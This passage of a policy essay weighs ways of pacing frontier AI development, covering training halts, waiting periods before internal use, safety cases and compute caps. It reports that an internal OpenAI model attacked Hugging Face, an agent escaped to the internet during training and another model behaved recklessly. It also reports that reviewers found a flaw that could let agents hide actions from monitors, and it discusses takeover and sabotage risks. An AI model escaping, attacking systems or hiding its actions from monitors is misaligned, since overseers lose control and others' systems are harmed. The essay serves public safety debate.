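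Some critics think the repairs don't address the main problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of its long-running model and disclosing the pause. But he objected that people had come to expect misaligned models, and responded only when the misalignment interfered with a planned deployment. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the attack on Hugging Face a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control, and pointed out that companies run models internally without the guardrails that customers' versions have. Kahn concluded more narrowly that the September escape showed OpenAI's first round of security work had not been enough.

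According to 杨, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the August pause to accumulating research findings, as abilities grew faster than staff expected and models showed varying degrees of misalignment. He reportedly denied that any single event had decided it. That may well be how the company's leaders saw it. But OpenAI wrote in a 1 September post that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was for hardening its training infrastructure, so it is hard to believe that the pause would have come when it did without the attack.

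Anthropic answered more generally by distinguishing two kinds of pacing. It described pacing within a company as a series of decisions to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the industry, it said, needs governments and should be verifiable. On this view, a company's own halts inevitably require case-by-case judgment, and binding rules should apply at the industry level. The distinction is reasonable, but a company can evidently write a binding rule for itself, since Anthropic's first policy contained one for its own runs.

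OpenAI promised to change its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) connected the rewrite with Astra's approach to the Critical threshold. Pachocki said some of the new protections already went beyond the existing framework. In November OpenAI described its safeguards for research, internal use and release, but by early December it appeared not to have published a revised framework.

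It is also somewhat unclear who would carry out the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Outside reviewers have had unusual access to these incidents. METR praised OpenAI's willingness to share broad sets of data on the Hugging Face attack, and Redwood called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded, among other things, that security controls should not depend on one another and that persistence, though valuable in a model, can make misalignment worse. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, and the two can extend that period. METR can read transcripts from outside the period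 of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

In a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. BNN Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. As far as the published accounts show, no outside reviewer had a say in when training could restart.

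On 1 December, ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarized a proposal from OpenAI that would make decisions about halting training less ad hoc. Developers would agree on thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going past each one. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a company holding back alone can fall behind its rivals. It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity is closely related to the loss that Anthropic had proposed for estimating effective compute in 2023, so the proposal would bring back something like the old compute trigger for the whole industry. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be, or what a developer would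 have to do to pass it.

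## Where in development a halt does most

OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds does not specify when during a model's development a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. A company or regulator could set a gate (a point that a model may not pass without approval or a delay) before training starts, at intervals during the run, before staff use the model, or before the model helps build its successor.

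### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's own steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay from September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which appeared on 30 November, outlines US legislation for this purpose. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, quotes the provisions that matter most here:

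- Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would cover alignment, monitoring and security.
- The government could block training, internal deployment or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would have to follow a defined process, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make this waiting period much longer.

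The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Amodei describes a spectrum from routine work that companies already give to models, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks that last stage may soon be possible and would be dangerous. A waiting period limits how fast this process can go without anyone having to decide how much help from AI is too much.

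Amodei still opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's argument that even this short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one and gives researchers time to study it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to competitive pressure on AI companies. Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

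Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose is to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

### The case for each gate

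Only a gate before training rules out overshoot, and it lets the company finish its security work before there is a new model to steal. But the company has to decide based on forecasts alone, and existing models can become more autonomous through RL and better scaffolding in the meantime.

It is also easy to pause at the wrong time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, because nobody knows when the critical period will come. A pause that ends before that period begins may not lengthen it, and could even shorten it. The paper argues that it would be better to have limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in.

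When a company decides at intervals during a run whether to continue, it can use evidence from the model itself. If the tests work, it can stop the model soon after a warning sign appears. *We're not ready*, an early essay on pausing and responsible scaling, describes a series of small scale-ups, each followed by a pause until developers know how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, a process that might reasonably take decades. The essay adds that developers would need a strong scientific understanding of AI to be sure of detecting the warning signs quickly.

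They don't have that understanding yet, and the staff judgments Anthropic relied on for automated research are hard to get mid-run. A gate at that stage can also discourage testing, because developers have a reason to take fewer checkpoints for testing if testing one holds up the training of the next (annawang, 2026, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*).

For that reason, annawang would require a wait before internal deployment and let training continue. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, for each checkpoint it might want to use. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, initially 10 and possibly rising to 90. The rule would cover a family of models once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. In an emergency,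 the auditor could release one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

This gate suits autonomy risks because internal use is usually when a model first gets broad access to a company's systems. Testers also have something close to the finished model and don't have to interrupt a run. The main weakness is that a model can act before it reaches the gate. The agent that got onto the internet in September was still in an RL run, and annawang's rule would have allowed that run to continue. A fixed review period may also be too short. Mythos Preview passed a 24-hour review and then behaved recklessly in real work. As models improve, annawang expects some problems to take longer to find, such as those involving many agents or long tasks.

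The fourth option is to let staff use a new model for most work but keep it out of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* made a detailed case for this in August, suggesting that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The rule would delay when a model could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself. The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it in their work, which would give society more warning. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might accept the rule too, because if they are right, it would barely slow research.

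However, the new model would still exist, and it could copy its weights or attack other systems while doing permitted work. Auditors would also have to decide which uses count as AI research, which is hard when the same model fixes bugs in ordinary software and in the code that trains its successor.

A wait before any internal use includes a wait before research use, so it protects against more than a research-only wait of the same length, but staff also lose the model's help with everything else. If a company will accept only one gate, this seems to me the best place for it on autonomy grounds, as long as live monitoring covers the RL run that comes before it.

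When the period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A period that starts when training ends would not cover any checkpoints that staff were already using, as Anthropic's staff did with early versions of Mythos Preview. Under annawang's rule, each checkpoint has its own period.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much Amodei's waiting period would delay two milestones. One is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The other is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

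| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The figures for the two earlier milestones are medians from wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's results broadly agree with Lifland's but don't independently support them, because both come from the same family of models.

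A wait doesn't stop research, because staff carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use. The time lost depends on how much the new model would have helped. A simple calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures model, shows how this works:

time lost = L × (1 − s₀ ÷ s₁)

L is the length of the wait, s₀ is the speed of research with the old model, and s₁ is the speed with the new one. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a 60-day wait sets research back about 5 days. If it would double the speed, the wait sets research back 30 days. The formula applies as long as developing the next model takes longer than the wait. After three generations that each doubled the speed, the total delay would be 90 days, longer than any single wait.

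This is why the estimated delays grow from one milestone to the next. It also means a waiting period has the most effect when AI is dramatically speeding up research, which is when people would most want one.

Lifland's estimates are generous because they assume that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could then release many small updates without triggering a wait, unless the rule compared each update with the last model subject to a wait, as annawang's does.

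The underlying forecast is also very sensitive to its assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures model by changing how fast AI improves at research taste, the judgment researchers use to choose experiments and interpret the results. In the original model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin kept that rate for judging whether small experiments will work at a larger scale, but lowered it to half a standard deviation for judging whether a good score reflects real value, which is harder to measure. This moved the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

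That change alone shifts the date by 20 months, several times the effect of any waiting period in the table. It would probably also reduce the effect of a wait, because researchers lose less by waiting for a new model if each one adds less to the speed of research.

Critics think 14 days is far too short in any case. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one. Gould and Bostock make a similar complaint about the longer, 60-day wait. They estimate that it would add about four months, whereas Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks.

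Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably, calling its effect non-negligible and the practice it provides useful. I agree that the practice may matter more than the delay, because Anthropic will have to work out which uses count as capabilities research and how to keep a model from being used in those ways. A law with a longer waiting period would require answers to both questions.

### Why delaying pretraining counts for so little

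Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. Six weeks is three times as long as Anthropic's waiting period.

The main reason is that the company's other research continues. During the six weeks, staff can look for better algorithms, prepare better data and train existing models further with RL. They can also run experiments on the chips that the new model would have used. Pretraining benefits from all this work when it starts. If better methods alone triple effective compute each year, six weeks of progress makes the run about 13% more efficient. A 100-day run then reaches its originally planned level in about 88 days, so the model is about 30 days late instead of 42.

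Those 30 days also apply to only one model, so the company loses little if improved versions of existing models can do most of the same research. In the formula above, a six-week delay sets the company back about 2.4 days if the late model would have made research 6% faster. The delay also happens only once, whereas the 14-day estimates assume the company waits after every new model throughout the period of rapid progress.

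The AI Futures model may exaggerate how much progress can continue without pretraining. It multiplies all training compute used so far by the current efficiency of the company's methods, so a new algorithm immediately raises the value of past training. In practice, a model doesn't benefit until the company spends compute on a new run or further training. The estimate of how much halting pretraining slows progress would therefore be too low, as Lifland suspects, but it is hard to say by how much.

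Amodei, by contrast, says six weeks is very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because a company can lose a valuable commercial lead without much changing the date at which dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate of two to three days also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. If the company uses the time to fix a security flaw that could have let someone steal the next model, the delay is worth far more than three days.

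A company would have to stop or shrink the research as well to delay dangerous capabilities by close to six weeks. That is the reasoning behind a cap on research compute.

### Capability thresholds or a cap on research compute

Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Reece, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could change as confidence in safety grows. Several people at or around the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, whatever their latest models can do.

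Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on thresholds. Under the system Westover criticizes, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control before deploying it. If it fails, it must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

Westover's first objection is that such a halt may come too late. The company keeps going at full speed until it is close to danger, and may then be unable to stop fast enough. Meanwhile, thieves could steal its algorithms, and a rival could use them to build a dangerous model that the company had decided not to build. This part of the argument is strongest against gates at deployment. A gate before training would stop the company earlier but would not protect algorithms that researchers had already discovered.

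The second objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects that they would officially approve dangerous models. The system could also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave, such as hacking evaluations, and it would let a biased regulator treat one company more harshly than another.

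Events in 2026 support much of this. Anthropic relied on one executive's judgment of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's safety case failed in September. But OpenAI stopped its runs because an assumption in that safety case had failed. A safety case can be useful even when it is wrong, if the company has written down what would prove it wrong and is watching for it.

The AI Futures Project had itself given the best reply in August, three months before Westover's post. It argued that a well-run system of safety cases would be better than a constant cap on research compute, because a cap gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when the risks are higher and capable models can help with safety research. Unlike a cap, a safety case also gives a company a particular reason to withdraw a model it has caught misbehaving and to choose a slower design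 whose reasoning people can read.

But the example in the same post shows how difficult the auditors' job would be. They would hold each of three leading companies to an average risk of about 1% a month that AI permanently takes control from people. As far as I can tell, no one can currently measure such a risk to within a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project accepted that the assessments would be subjective and that this option would need more preparation than its others, so the disagreement with Westover is largely about what to do first.

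*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research might work. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. In the paper's example, the company starts out using 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, and under a cap it would move most of that to serving customers, monitoring for misuse and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by a year.

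That is several times what a 60- to 90-day wait achieves in Lifland's estimates, although Larsen and Dean doubt that even a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. The figure also depends on how much research relies on computing power rather than clever ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The assumption, which the paper admits is contestable, rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. If AI researchers could make rapid progress with few experiments, a cap would slow them less.

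A cap is easier to check than a safety case, because an auditor can count chip-hours without having to predict what a model will do. The difficulty is deciding which jobs count towards the cap. Many experiments improve both safety and capability, and Larsen and Dean would count all of them. A company might also hide some of its chips, or train its models on data from customers' use. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* would therefore add a limit on the compute in any single training run as a backstop against evasion, along with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap.

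Neither method makes the other unnecessary. A cap doesn't detect dangerous abilities, and a model could still cross a threshold under one, though it would do so later. But slower growth makes every interval and buffer last longer. If a cap reduced the growth of effective compute from ninefold to threefold a year, a sixfold safety buffer would last 19.6 months instead of 9.8. Testers would have twice as long to run tests, and the company would have twice as long to prepare safeguards, without any change to the thresholds.

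The usual objection to halting, which Anthropic made in February, is that a developer that halts alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Amodei now makes a version of it about authoritarian states. A rule for every American company would deal with the objection as it applies to domestic rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind, but that it would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and algorithms. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that it would be a blunder to pause and later resume from a worse position, which is a reason to keep a halt well within that lead. A company acting alone has less time before rivals catch up, though Amodei concedes that setting a good example works to some extent even for a company that has fallen behind, and Mowshowitz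 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason for Anthropic to race less. These answers are good enough for a halt of weeks or a national slowdown of up to a year, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small, which would probably require an agreement with China.
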